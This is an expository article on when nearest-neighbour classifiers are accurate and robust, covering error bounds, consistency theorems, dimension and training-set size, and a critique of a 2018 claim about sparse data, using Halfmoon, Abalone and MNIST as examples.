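# When nearest-neighbour classifiers are accurate and robust: training-set size, dimension and the case of MNIST

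## Nearest-neighbour classifiers, dense and sparse data, and the claim to be tested

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a machine-learning method that labels a new item by finding the most similar items of known category and copying their label. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the *Book of Optics*, which Alhazen wrote in the early 11th century, and its statistical analysis to two unpublished technical reports by Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges in 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, given an unlimited supply of examples, copying the single nearest one leads to at most twice as many errors as the best possible method. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, remarked that in this sense the nearest neighbour alone contains half the information about the category that an infinite sample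 does.

Real training sets are finite, and teachers and researchers usually say the method works on them when there are many examples relative to the dimension of the data (the number of measurements that describe each item) and has trouble when there are few. Stanford University's *K-nearest neighbors*, a page of course notes on the version of the method that predicts a number instead of a category, describes an extreme case in which the measurements far outnumber the examples and no example has a near neighbour. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

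### How the rule works

In *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi describe an observation as a vector x of d numbers with an unknown class y. A classifier is any function that turns x into a guess at y, and it errs when the guess differs from y.

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) uses n training examples, each a vector with a label. To classify a new input, it computes the distance from the input to all n examples, finds the k closest, and outputs the most common label among them. When k = 1, the classifier is usually called 1-NN and outputs the label of the closest example.

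Suppose the new input lies at (0, 0) and there are five training examples in the plane:

| Training example | Label | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2.00 |
| (−2, 1) | 0 | 2.24 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3.00 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 4.24 |

1-NN outputs 1. 3-NN outputs 0, because two of the three closest examples have label 0. 5-NN outputs 1 again, but it uses all five training examples, so it would output 1 for any input. A useful k is large enough that one odd example doesn't decide the output, and small enough that the output still depends on the input.

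The distances here are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of squared differences between coordinates, but the rule also works with other distances. If shellfish are described by length in millimetres and weight in grams, switching from grams to kilograms would change which animals count as neighbours. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of measurements or distance can make prediction impossible, however many examples there are.

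### Errors that no training set removes

If the measurements do not fully determine the class, the same x can turn up with different labels. In a two-class problem with labels 0 and 1, the label probability η(x) is the probability that an input at x has label 1. Where η(x) = 0.7, a classifier that answers 1 is wrong 30% of the time and a classifier that answers 0 is wrong 70% of the time. The best policy is therefore to answer 1 wherever η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 everywhere else. This policy is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes error:

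R* = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))],

where E stands for the average over inputs. Carnegie Mellon University's *k-Nearest Neighbors*, a set of lecture notes, contains the same rule with the reminder that even this optimal classifier will not generally reach zero error.

In practice η is unknown, so k-NN estimates η(x) by the share of 1s among the k nearest neighbours of x. Taking the majority label is the same as comparing this share with 1/2. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It cannot exceed 1 − R*, except by chance in the draw of test inputs.

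### Inputs that somebody has altered

A classifier can do well on ordinary inputs but fail on ones that an adversary has changed slightly. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign defaced just enough for an autonomous vehicle to recognise it as a yield sign. The paper measures resistance to such changes by the robustness radius ρ(f, x), which is the distance from x to the closest input that the classifier f labels differently.

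A classifier can have a large radius and still be inaccurate. One that outputs 1 everywhere has an unlimited radius at every input but is wrong on every input of class 0. Robust accuracy for a change of size r is therefore the share of test inputs that f labels correctly and at which ρ(f, x) is at least r. Wang and colleagues call this astuteness, and it is also commonly called adversarial accuracy. It can never be higher than clean accuracy, and it is harder to measure, because one would have to show that no small change causes an error. Wang and colleagues approximated it by attacking their classifiers with standard methods and counting the inputs that stayed correct. Any error in this estimate is upward, because a stronger attack might have succeeded where these failed.

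The ℓ2 size of a change is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one coordinate. Wang and colleagues used ℓ2. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) defined the radius for any norm, including ℓ∞.

In the example with five training points, the shortest ℓ2 route to a different 1-NN output leads from (0, 0) to (−0.6, 0.2), a distance of 0.63. There the example at (−2, 1), with label 0, draws level with the one at (1, 0). The smallest ℓ∞ change leads instead to (−0.5, 0.5) and has size 0.5. (The classifier still finds its neighbours by Euclidean distance in both cases; only the measure of the adversary's change differs.)

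The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes of a change can differ far more in 784 dimensions than in two. If an adversary shifts every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1, on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white has size 1 under both. A radius therefore means little unless the norm is given. ℓ∞ is useless for some data because, as Yang and colleagues note, any two different points are exactly 1 apart under it when every feature is binary.

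### Halfmoon, Abalone and MNIST

Wang and colleagues chose three datasets for their experiments because the amount of training data relative to dimension differs so much between them.

Halfmoon is an artificial, two-dimensional dataset. Its points lie along two interleaving half circles, one for each class, with random noise added. The function *make_moons* in the Python library scikit-learn generates data of this kind. Wang and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2, enough for points of both classes to appear in the gap between the half circles. There η(x) is neither 0 nor 1, so even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes.

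The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Abalone* (1995) contains real measurements of 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish. To find an abalone's age, a biologist cuts through the shell, stains it and counts the rings under a microscope; the number of rings plus 1.5 gives the age in years. The dataset records the ring counts along with measurements that are easier to obtain. Wang and colleagues set the task of deciding from seven of these (length, diameter, height and four weights) whether an animal is older than 10.5 years, which means it has ten rings or more. According to the repository, age may also depend on factors missing from the table, such as weather and location, which affect the food supply. Two animals with identical measurements can therefore differ in age, and no amount of training data would let a classifier tell them apart.

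MNIST is a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so its pixel values form a vector with 784 coordinates. Wang and colleagues used only the 1s and 7s, and only 1,000 training images of each.

| Dataset | Dimension d | Training examples n | Test inputs | n/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
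| Abalone | 7 | 500 | 100 | 71 |
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 784 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 77 |

The last row did not figure in the 2018 experiments, but it matters for reading them.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" has two unrelated uses, and MNIST invites both.

In one sense, data are sparse when there are too few training points for most test points to have one nearby. This kind of sparsity depends on n and on the space the data occupy, and adding examples removes it.

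In the other sense, a vector is sparse when most of its entries are zero. MNIST images are sparse in this sense because the dataset's makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and placed the box inside a 28 by 28 frame. At most 400 of the 784 pixels can therefore be nonzero, and at least 384 must be zero. More examples would not change this, and it does not need to change, because a pixel that is zero in every image adds nothing to the distance between any two images. Removing such a pixel would have no effect on k-NN's results.

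Wang and colleagues were referring to a shortage of training points. They contrast MNIST with "denser datasets", meaning those with high or medium amounts of training data relative to dimension. From here on, "sparse" means only having few training points relative to dimension.

### The claim of 2018

The claim comes from an experiment on robustness by Wang and colleagues, who modified 1-NN to first delete some training points close to points of the opposite class. Under attack, the modified classifier showed a clearer advantage on Halfmoon and Abalone than on MNIST. They attributed the difference to the size of the training set relative to the dimension, and added that a large training set is the setting where nearest neighbours "work well in general". They called MNIST "the sparse dataset". A year later, Yang and colleagues repeated the general point, writing that methods of this family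 "typically apply to dense data in lower dimensional spaces".

Both papers use the sentence as background. Wang and colleagues used it to interpret their results on attacked inputs and did not test it for clean accuracy. Testing this would require varying n within one dataset, or varying the dimension while holding the rest fixed. They compared three datasets that differ in subject, noise and difficulty as well as in n/d.

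The clean accuracies in the paper's appendix fit the claim badly. They belong to stand-in classifiers, which an attacker trains to imitate a classifier they cannot access. The closest stand-in for ordinary 1-NN reached 98.9% on MNIST 1 versus 7, 95.6% on Halfmoon and 61.3% on Abalone. On MNIST it gave the same answer as 1-NN for 99.3% of test images, so 1-NN itself was wrong on at most about 1.8% of them (1.1% where the stand-in erred, plus 0.7% where the two disagreed). MNIST, the sparsest of the three datasets, was therefore apparently the easiest. This shows that n/d alone is not enough to rank datasets by how accurate nearest neighbours will be on them. It does not refute the claim, because Abalone's noise limits every classifier, and a low score there need not come from a shortage of examples.

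"Large relative to the dimension" has no fixed meaning. If it means the ratio n/d, then the full MNIST training set, at 77, is slightly denser than the Abalone sample, at 71, which Wang and colleagues placed on the favourable side. "Sparse" would then describe their selection of 2,000 images but not the full MNIST training set. Using this ratio also assumes that each added dimension requires a fixed number of extra examples. Nothing in the k-NN rule justifies that assumption, and each dimension might require far more.

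It is also unclear which dimension to use. Appending 1,000 zeros to every point in the Halfmoon data raises d to 1,002 and lowers n/d from 1,000 to about 2, below the figure for MNIST 1 versus 7. But the distances between points don't change, so neither do the outputs of k-NN. k-NN depends on how the data spread out, which can be described by the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary near a given point. This is still 2 for the padded Halfmoon data, and it may be far below 784 for handwritten digits, since a pen stroke darkens neighbouring pixels together and most arrangements of 784 grey values look nothing like a digit.

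Finally, the claim conflates clean accuracy with robust accuracy. "Work well" ordinarily refers to clean accuracy, but the experiment that prompted the remark was about robust accuracy, which can be low when clean accuracy is high, even with plentiful data. Wang and colleagues proved that if k stays fixed while n grows, then under mild conditions the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Where η(x) = 0.95, for example, 1-NN is right about nine times in ten, but one training point in twenty has the label 0. As the training points become denser, an adversary needs a smaller and smaller change to the input to make one of those points its nearest neighbour. More data can therefore drive robust accuracy towards zero there while clean accuracy stays high.

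## What decides the error of a nearest-neighbour vote

No classifier can do better than the Bayes error R*, so the theory of k-NN is about how far above R* its error lies. Some results describe this gap as the training set grows without end, and others bound it for a training set of a particular size.

### The limit for 1-NN

Take a test input x in a two-class problem and keep adding training examples. If x lies where inputs do occur, some example eventually falls within any given distance of it, so the nearest neighbour moves closer and closer to x. The neighbour's label probability then approaches η(x), provided η doesn't behave too wildly around x. In the limit 1-NN compares two independent draws, the true label of x and the label of its neighbour, and each of them is 1 with probability η(x). The classifier errs when the draws differ. The true label is 1 and the neighbour's is 0 with probability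 η(x)(1 − η(x)), and the reverse is equally likely, so the average over inputs is

1-NN error → E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))].

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, compared this limit with R*. The Bayes classifier's error at x is m(x), the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). The product η(1 − η) equals m(1 − m), so the limit is 2E[m] − 2E[m²]. E[m] is R*, and E[m²] is at least R*² because the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean. The limit is therefore at most 2R*(1 − R*), and it equals this bound when m(x) is the same everywhere.

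Cover and Hart assumed that every x is either a point where η is continuous or a value with positive probability. Devroye and colleagues prove the limit for every distribution of vectors with d coordinates. They also point out that the limit is the same for many different distances. Switching the shellfish weights from grams to kilograms would therefore not change the error that 1-NN approaches.

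Suppose η(x) = 0.25 everywhere. The Bayes classifier always outputs 0 and is wrong 25% of the time. The limit for 1-NN is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. For 3-NN, the majority label is 1 when at least two of the three neighbours have label 1, which happens with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156. Whenever the vote goes the wrong way, the chance of error is 0.75 instead of 0.25, so the limit is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.156 = 0.328. The same calculation works for any odd k:

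| k | Probability that the majority label is 1 | Limiting error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.104 | 0.302 |
| 11 | 0.034 | 0.267 |
| Bayes classifier | – | 0.250 |

For a fixed k, Devroye and colleagues show that the limiting error is at most R*(1 + √(2/k)) under any distribution, where R* is the Bayes error. With k = 200, that is at most 10% above R*. If R* is zero, even 1-NN has a limiting error of zero, so a larger k cannot lower it.

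### Consistency, and why it promises nothing at a given n

The table suggests letting k grow with n. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that if k goes to infinity while k/n goes to zero, the error of k-NN tends to R* for every distribution in a finite-dimensional Euclidean space. Statisticians call this property universal consistency. Increasing k averages out the randomness of the labels, and shrinking k/n keeps the neighbours close to x. Setting k to roughly √n meets both conditions.

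A proof has to rule out that a few training points with unusual labels are neighbours to a large share of all inputs. Stone ruled this out with a geometric argument. In the plane, the space around a training point z can be divided into six 60-degree wedges. If two other points lie in the same wedge, the one farther from z is closer to the other point than to z. So only the k points closest to z in each wedge can have z among their k nearest neighbours, and z can be a neighbour to at most 6k points. In d dimensions, cones replace the wedges, and the number needed depends only on d.

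Consistency concerns only the limit as n grows, so it doesn't determine the error at any particular n. Devroye and colleagues show this with an example in which the input is one of K equally likely values and a coin toss fixes each value's label beforehand. The input determines the label, so R* = 0, but any method can only guess the label of a value that didn't occur in the training set. Averaged over the coin tosses, the error is at least ½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 2,000 training examples and K = 20,000, this bound is about 45%, so at least one assignment of labels produces an error that high. With a hundred million examples and K = 1 billion, the bound is also about 45%.

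In this construction the bad distribution changes with n, but Devroye and colleagues also show that the error can fall arbitrarily slowly on a single fixed distribution. For any classification method and any decreasing sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero and starts no higher than 1/16, there is a distribution with R* = 0 on which the expected error is at least the n-th number of the sequence at every n. Restricting how the inputs are distributed does not prevent this. Requiring η to be infinitely differentiable does not prevent it either, because a smooth function can still swing between 0 and 1 as often as one likes.

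The Abalone data show how little we can infer from the limit. In the 2018 experiments, the closest stand-in for 1-NN was wrong on 38.7% of test animals. If 1-NN had the same error rate, and 500 training examples were as good as infinitely many, Cover and Hart's inequality would put the Bayes error between 26% and 38.7%. Most of the error would then be unavoidable, because the features don't fully determine the labels. But nothing justifies assuming that 500 examples are enough. The Bayes error could be far lower, with a shortage of examples causing the rest of the error.

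### Balls that hold k/n of the probability

A bound for a given n must account for how much η varies among the neighbours of x. In *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) gave what Chen and Shah consider arguably the most general such bound so far. It measures a neighbourhood by its probability mass μ, the share of all inputs that fall inside it, rather than by its radius.

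A ball around x with probability mass p contains about np of the n training points. The k nearest neighbours of x therefore lie in a ball of mass about k/n. With k = 20 and n = 2,000, the vote at x uses training points from the closest 1% of the population. The radius of that ball may be much smaller where inputs are common than where they are rare.

The share of 1s among the k neighbours estimates η(B), the average of η over this ball B, rather than η(x). Because the share is an average of k random labels, it differs from η(B) by an amount of order 1/√k. The vote at x is reliable when η(B) is on the same side of 1/2 as η(x) and differs from 1/2 by more than this sampling error.

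Chaudhuri and Dasgupta formalise this using a mass p and a margin Δ. An input x with η(x) > 1/2 belongs to the effective interior of class 1 if the average η(B) is at least 1/2 + Δ for every ball B centred at x, up to the ball whose mass reaches p. The effective interior of class 0 is defined the same way, with η(x) < 1/2 and averages of at most 1/2 − Δ. All remaining inputs form the effective boundary, ∂(p, Δ).

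Their Theorem 1 holds for any k < n and any δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

share of inputs where k-NN and the Bayes classifier differ ≤ δ + μ(∂(p, Δ)),

where

p = (k/n) / (1 − √((4/k) ln(2/δ))) and Δ = min(1/2, √((1/k) ln(2/δ))).

The proof shows that k-NN can differ from the Bayes classifier at a point x outside the effective boundary only if too few training points fell in the ball of mass p to supply all k neighbours, or if the neighbours' labels average at least Δ away from η(B). The formulas make p somewhat larger than k/n and Δ somewhat larger than 1/√k, so that the probability of either failure is at most δ² at any such x. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, these failures affect at most a share δ of all inputs.

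The theorem also bounds the extra error. Where k-NN and the Bayes classifier differ, k-NN's chance of error is higher by |1 − 2η(x)|, which is close to 0 when η(x) is near 1/2. This increase is at most 1, so k-NN's error exceeds R* by no more than the share of inputs on which the two classifiers differ.

If n = 2,000, k = 100 and δ = 0.05, then p = 0.081 and Δ = 0.19. An input with η(x) > 1/2 counts as safe if the average of η is at least 0.69 in every ball around it that holds up to 8.1% of the population. These figures are conservative, and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee when k is small. With δ = 0.05, the denominator in p is positive only when k is at least 15, and for k = 1 or 2 it is negative whatever δ is. The theorem therefore doesn't cover 1-NN, which Wang and colleagues modified in their experiments.

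Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also give a lower bound on how often k-NN disagrees with the Bayes classifier. Consider the inputs with η(x) > 1/2 for which η(B) is at most 1/2 + 1/√k in every ball B of mass between k/n and (k + √k + 1)/n, along with the inputs that meet the mirrored condition for class 0. At each of these inputs, k-NN disagrees with the Bayes classifier with probability at least c₀, a positive constant that is the same for all distributions and all n and k. This is because the neighbours fill a ball in this range of masses reasonably often, and when they do, noise of size 1/√k tips the vote reasonably often. The expected share of disagreements is therefore at least c₀ times the mass of this set. When η is smooth, the set is comparable to the effective boundary for p = k/n and Δ = 1/√k, so a better proof could not remove the boundary's contribution from the upper bound.

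### Inputs far from the class boundary

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta illustrate the idea with an example in which the inputs lie on a line and the two classes occupy separate intervals, so every label is certain. A vote at x can fail only if the interval around x that holds k/n of the probability includes a substantial portion of the wrong class. This doesn't happen when x is well inside its own class, whether the inputs there are spread smoothly or in clumps.

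For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 to the left of 1/2 and label 1 to the right. A ball of mass p that is centred a distance t to the right of 1/2 and reaches across the border has an average label probability of 1/2 + t/p. This is at least 1/2 + Δ once t is at least pΔ, so the effective boundary is a strip of width 2pΔ around the border. With n = 2,000, k = 100 and δ = 0.05, the strip holds 3.1% of the inputs, and Theorem 1 guarantees at most 8.1% disagreement. The other 96.9% of inputs contribute to this bound only through the allowance δ.

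The actual error can be much smaller than the guarantee. In this example, 1-NN switches from predicting 0 to predicting 1 halfway between the two training points on either side of the border, so the expected error is about 1/(2n), or 0.025%.

In their other example the classes overlap, so η lies between 0 and 1, and one class has a very jagged density far from where η crosses 1/2. This jaggedness would make useless an older kind of bound that uses a single constant to limit how fast η can change with distance anywhere in the space. It has no effect on k-NN, since the votes in that region are lopsided anyway. Near the crossing, the error depends on how much η changes within a given probability mass rather than a given distance.

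The effective boundary also explains why ranking the three datasets by n/d worked so poorly. Neither n nor d indicates how many inputs lie near the class boundary. That share also depends on how much the classes overlap, so it can be very small even with few training points, or large even with many.

### The choice of k

Raising k has opposite effects on the two quantities that define the effective boundary. The noise 1/√k falls, but the ball of mass k/n grows and includes inputs that resemble x less. Which effect matters more depends on the data. When η(x) = 0.25 everywhere, a larger ball adds no error, so the best k is as large as possible. In the example where labels are certain on either side of 1/2, the strip has a width of about 2√k/n, up to a factor that depends on δ, so small values of k are best.

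Between these extremes, suppose that the average of η over a ball of mass p differs from η at its centre by at most L·p^α, for some constants L and α. A small α means that η can change sharply within a small share of the population. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta show that the effective boundary then contains only inputs with

|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ 1/√k + L(k/n)^α,

up to constants and a logarithm. The right-hand side is smallest when its two terms are of similar size, which gives a k proportional to n^(2α/(2α+1)). Leaving aside the constant of proportionality, α = 1 gives k ≈ 160 for 2,000 training examples and k ≈ 1,500 for 60,000. With α = 0.1 the values are only about 4 and 6. High dimension tends to make α small, because α is inversely proportional to d when η has a given smoothness in ordinary distance. (Robustness to altered inputs calls for a larger k than clean accuracy does.)

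The error that remains at the best k depends on how often η(x) is close to 1/2. A margin condition requires that, for every t, the share of inputs with |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C·t^β, where C and β are constants and a larger β means fewer such inputs. Under this condition, the expected error exceeds R* by at most a constant times n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+1)). With α = 1, halving the bound on the excess takes eight times as many examples if β = 0, but only 2.8 times as many if β = 1. If no input has η(x) within some fixed distance of 1/2, the share of disagreements falls exponentially in n when k is a suitable fixed fraction of n.

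These bounds don't give a practitioner a number to use because, as Chen and Shah observe, they depend on quantities that are hard to estimate from real data, such as the probability of landing near the true class boundary. Devroye and colleagues go further, noting that a training set cannot reveal whether η satisfies general conditions such as being twice differentiable. In practice, people try several values of k and keep the one with the lowest error on labelled examples they have set aside. The formulas still help explain why the best k on one dataset can be poor on another.

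### Where k-NN is consistent, and where it can fail

k-NN needs only a distance between inputs, so it also works on objects that are not lists of numbers. Stone's theorem covers only Euclidean spaces. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta proved consistency in every space and for every distribution where the averages of η over smaller and smaller balls around x converge to η(x), for almost every x. This holds, for example, if doubling the radius of a ball never multiplies its mass by more than some fixed factor.

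Pestov (2026) completed the description of the spaces in which k-NN is consistent for every distribution, in *Universal Consistency of the k-NN Rule in Metric Spaces and Nagata Dimension*. The description uses a notion of dimension due to the mathematician Jun-iti Nagata. The Nagata dimension is one less than the largest number of balls that can share a point when none of them contains the centre of another. On a line, at most two such balls can share a point, so the dimension is 1. In the plane the maximum is five, so the dimension is 4. Five discs of radius 1 centred at the corners of a regular pentagon inscribed in a circle of radius 1 all contain the middle of the pentagon but not each other's centres. A sixth disc is impossible for the same reason that six wedges were enough in Stone's argument. The Nagata dimension is finite for every finite-dimensional Euclidean space.

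The shared point is closer to each of the centres than the centres are to one another. If it is a training point, it can be the nearest neighbour of unrelated inputs, and the Nagata dimension limits how many. Pestov's theorem applies to complete separable metric spaces, which include most spaces used in analysis. In such a space, k-NN is universally consistent exactly when the space is a union of countably many pieces, each with finite Nagata dimension within the whole space at small enough distances. The limiting error of 1-NN is always at most twice the Bayes error under exactly the same condition.

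Where the condition does not hold, Pestov constructs a distribution on which k-NN fails. Half of the probability is on isolated points with label 1, which appear many times in a large training set. The other half is spread thinly over inputs with label 0, each of which is closer to one of the isolated points than to nearly all other inputs with label 0. For an increasing sequence of values of n, copies of an isolated point win the vote almost everywhere, so k-NN outputs 1. Its error approaches 1/2 along this sequence, although the Bayes error is zero.

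This can happen even in spaces that look harmless, such as the Heisenberg group, which consists of ordinary three-dimensional points with an unusual distance, under which a point at height z directly above the origin is √z away from it. Pestov had earlier claimed that k-NN was universally consistent there, relying on a 2006 theorem by Cérou and Guyader that turned out to need a stronger assumption. The theorem assumed that, at any single small radius, the average of η around x is close to η(x) for most x. But k-NN uses a different radius at every input, and the radius it uses could be bad for each input even though any single radius is bad for only a few inputs. Even on the real line, there is a distance that keeps the same points close together as the usual one but makes k-NN fail for some distribution.

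Learning can still be possible in spaces where k-NN fails. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (Györfi, Pestov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an infinite-dimensional space where k-NN fails on some distributions with certain labels, no matter how k grows, provided k/n goes to zero. Another method, OptiNet, is consistent in that space, as in every separable metric space.

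Halfmoon, Abalone and MNIST all lie in finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces, so k-NN is consistent on all three, meaning its error approaches the Bayes error as the training set grows. On MNIST, however, this may take far more examples because the data has 784 dimensions.

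## How many training examples each added dimension costs

k-NN relies on η changing little between an input x and its neighbours. For a given number of training examples, the neighbours lie farther away in a space of higher dimension, and this assumption becomes less safe.

### The distance to the nearest training point

Suppose that every coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and that the n training points lie evenly over the resulting d-dimensional cube. Cut the cube into n equal smaller cubes, so that each holds one training point on average. Each small cube has volume 1/n, so its side is

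n^(−1/d).

If n training points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the nearest one to a typical input is about n^(-1/d) away, up to a factor that depends on d but hardly on n. For example, a hundred points are spaced 0.01 apart on a line, 0.1 apart in a square, where they form a 10 by 10 grid, and about 0.22 apart in a three-dimensional cube.

Halving the spacing between training points means cutting each small cube in two along each of its d coordinates, which makes 2^d smaller cubes. Each of these needs its own training point, so the training set must be 2^d times as large. That is 4 times as large in two dimensions, 128 times in seven, and about 10^236 times in 784.

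| Dataset | d | n | n/d | Spacing n^(−1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Abalone | 7 | 500 | 71 | 0.41 |
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 784 | 2,000 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 784 | 60,000 | 77 | 0.99 |

The last column is calculated as if every feature were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each dataset filled the resulting cube evenly. Real data don't fill it evenly. Images of digits occupy a tiny part of the 784-dimensional cube, and the error of k-NN can depend on their intrinsic dimension rather than the number of pixels. The figure of 0.99 therefore describes the raw pixel space, not the digits.

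Even so, the table shows why n/d is a poor measure of density. The full MNIST training set has a slightly higher n/d than the Abalone sample, but its spacing is 0.99 of the cube's side, compared with 0.41 for Abalone. Increasing the number of MNIST images from 2,000 to 60,000 only reduces the spacing from 0.990 to 0.986.

A spacing of ε takes n = ε^(−d) points, so log n = d × log(1/ε). Each doubling of n therefore halves the spacing along one coordinate. Starting from a single point, it takes just under eleven doublings to reach 2,000 points. In Halfmoon, eleven doublings halve the spacing along both coordinates five times, with one doubling left over. The 500 abalone take just under nine doublings, enough to halve the spacing along all seven coordinates once and along two of them again. In MNIST, eleven doublings halve the spacing once along 11 of the 784 coordinates, and the full training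 set extends this to 16. For n to be "large relative to the dimension", log n would have to be large relative to d, which is a much stronger requirement than a large n/d.

These figures leave out the factor that also grows with dimension. The diagonal of a cube in d dimensions is √d times its side, which is 28 times in 784 dimensions. Two points in the same cube of side 0.99 can therefore be 27.7 apart.

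### From distance to error

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) turn this reasoning into a bound on the error of 1-NN. They assume η is Lipschitz with constant c, meaning that η(x) and η(x′) differ by at most c times the distance between x and x′. They assume nothing about how the inputs are distributed within the unit cube.

If η were the same at x and at its nearest neighbour, 1-NN would misclassify x with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), Cover and Hart's limiting value, which is at most twice the Bayes classifier's error at x. A difference in η between the two points can raise this probability by at most the size of the difference, and the Lipschitz condition limits the difference to c times the distance between the points. Averaged over inputs and training sets, the error of 1-NN is therefore at most 2R* plus c times the expected distance to the nearest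 neighbour.

To bound the distance, they cut the cube into boxes of side ε. If the box that contains x also contains a training point, the nearest neighbour is at most ε√d away. If the box is empty, the neighbour could be as far away as the opposite corner of the whole cube, a distance of √d. A box of probability mass p is empty with probability at most e^(−pn), so the chance that x falls in this particular box and finds it empty is at most p × e^(−pn). This product is never more than 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718, whatever p is. With r boxes, the chance of landing in an empty one is therefore at most r/(en). Smaller boxes shorten the distance within a box, but there are more of them to be empty. Setting ε = 2n^(−1/(d+1)) balances the two effects and gives

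expected error of 1-NN ≤ 2R* + 4c√d × n^(−1/(d+1)).

The exponent is −1/(d+1) instead of −1/d because the argument has to cover every distribution of inputs, including ones that put very little probability in many boxes. Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, derives the same bound in the same way for a cube with sides of length 2.

For the last term to be below some target τ, n has to be at least (4c√d/τ)^(d+1), which grows exponentially with d. At realistic sample sizes, the bound is often vacuous. If some inputs certainly have label 0 and others certainly have label 1, then c is at least 1/√d, because no two points of the unit cube are farther apart than √d. The last term is then at least 4n^(−1/(d+1)), which is below 1 only when n exceeds 4^(d+1). That threshold is 64 in two dimensions and 65,536 in seven, and it has 473 digits in 784 dimensions. The bound therefore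 gives no guarantee for a seven-feature problem of this kind with 500 examples, or even with all 4,177 abalone in the repository.

Voting among more neighbours does not help here. For k of at least 10, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the bound

expected error of k-NN ≤ (1 + √(8/k))R* + (6c√d + k) × n^(−1/(d+1)).

A larger k brings the multiple of R* closer to 1 but also increases the last term. With k = 200 and Halfmoon's 2,000 training points, the multiple is 1.2, but the last term is at least 16.

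### Problems that really do need exponentially many examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a lower bound, which shows that the upper bound is not large merely because its proof is loose. For any c > 1 and any classification method, there is a distribution on the unit cube, with a c-Lipschitz η and a Bayes error of zero, on which the method's error is above 1/4 as long as n is at most (c + 1)^d / 2.

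The construction places all inputs on a grid of points 1/c apart, which has (c + 1)^d points when c is a whole number. At that spacing η can jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring points without violating the Lipschitz condition, so every assignment of labels to the grid is allowed. This repeats the coin-toss example of Devroye and colleagues on a grid. With half as many examples as grid points, about 60% of the points are missing from the training set, and guessing their labels gives an average error of about 30%.

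With c = 2, the threshold (c + 1)^d / 2 is 4.5 in two dimensions and 1,093 in seven. Some seven-dimensional problem with this modest variation in η is therefore too hard for any method with 500 examples, though the theorem does not show that Abalone is such a problem. In two dimensions, 2,000 examples fall below the threshold only if c is about 63 or more, meaning that η can go from 0 to 1 within one sixty-third of the cube's side. The theorem shows that a Lipschitz condition alone cannot guarantee a low error in high dimension, for k-NN or any other classifier.

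### The best possible rate under smoothness and margin conditions

The Lipschitz condition is one case of a more general notion called Hölder smoothness. For an exponent s between 0 and 1, η has smoothness s if

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖^s

for some constant L, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between x and x′. The case s = 1 is the Lipschitz condition, and a smaller s allows sharper local changes. For s above 1, η must have derivatives, and the polynomial that matches them at x must approximate η nearby with an error of at most L × ‖x − x′‖^s.

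Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, combined smoothness s with the margin condition, under which the share of inputs with |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C·t^β. They also assumed that the density of inputs is bounded and never drops below some positive level in the region where inputs occur. The excess error over R* that the best classifier can guarantee for all such distributions then falls in proportion to

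n^(−s(1+β)/(2s+d)),

where n is the number of training examples, d the dimension, s the smoothness of η and β the margin exponent. Statisticians call this the minimax rate. (In the paper's own notation β is the smoothness and α the margin exponent, so the rate reads n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).)

The rate follows from quantities already introduced for k-NN. If the density stays above a positive level, a ball of radius r holds a mass of at least some constant times r^d. A ball of mass p then has a radius of at most about p^(1/d), and η changes within it by at most about p^(s/d). So the exponent α, which described how η changes with probability mass, is s/d, as Chaudhuri and Dasgupta show. The k that balances label noise against the drift in η is then n^(2s/(2s+d)), which makes both about

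δ = n^(−s/(2s+d)).

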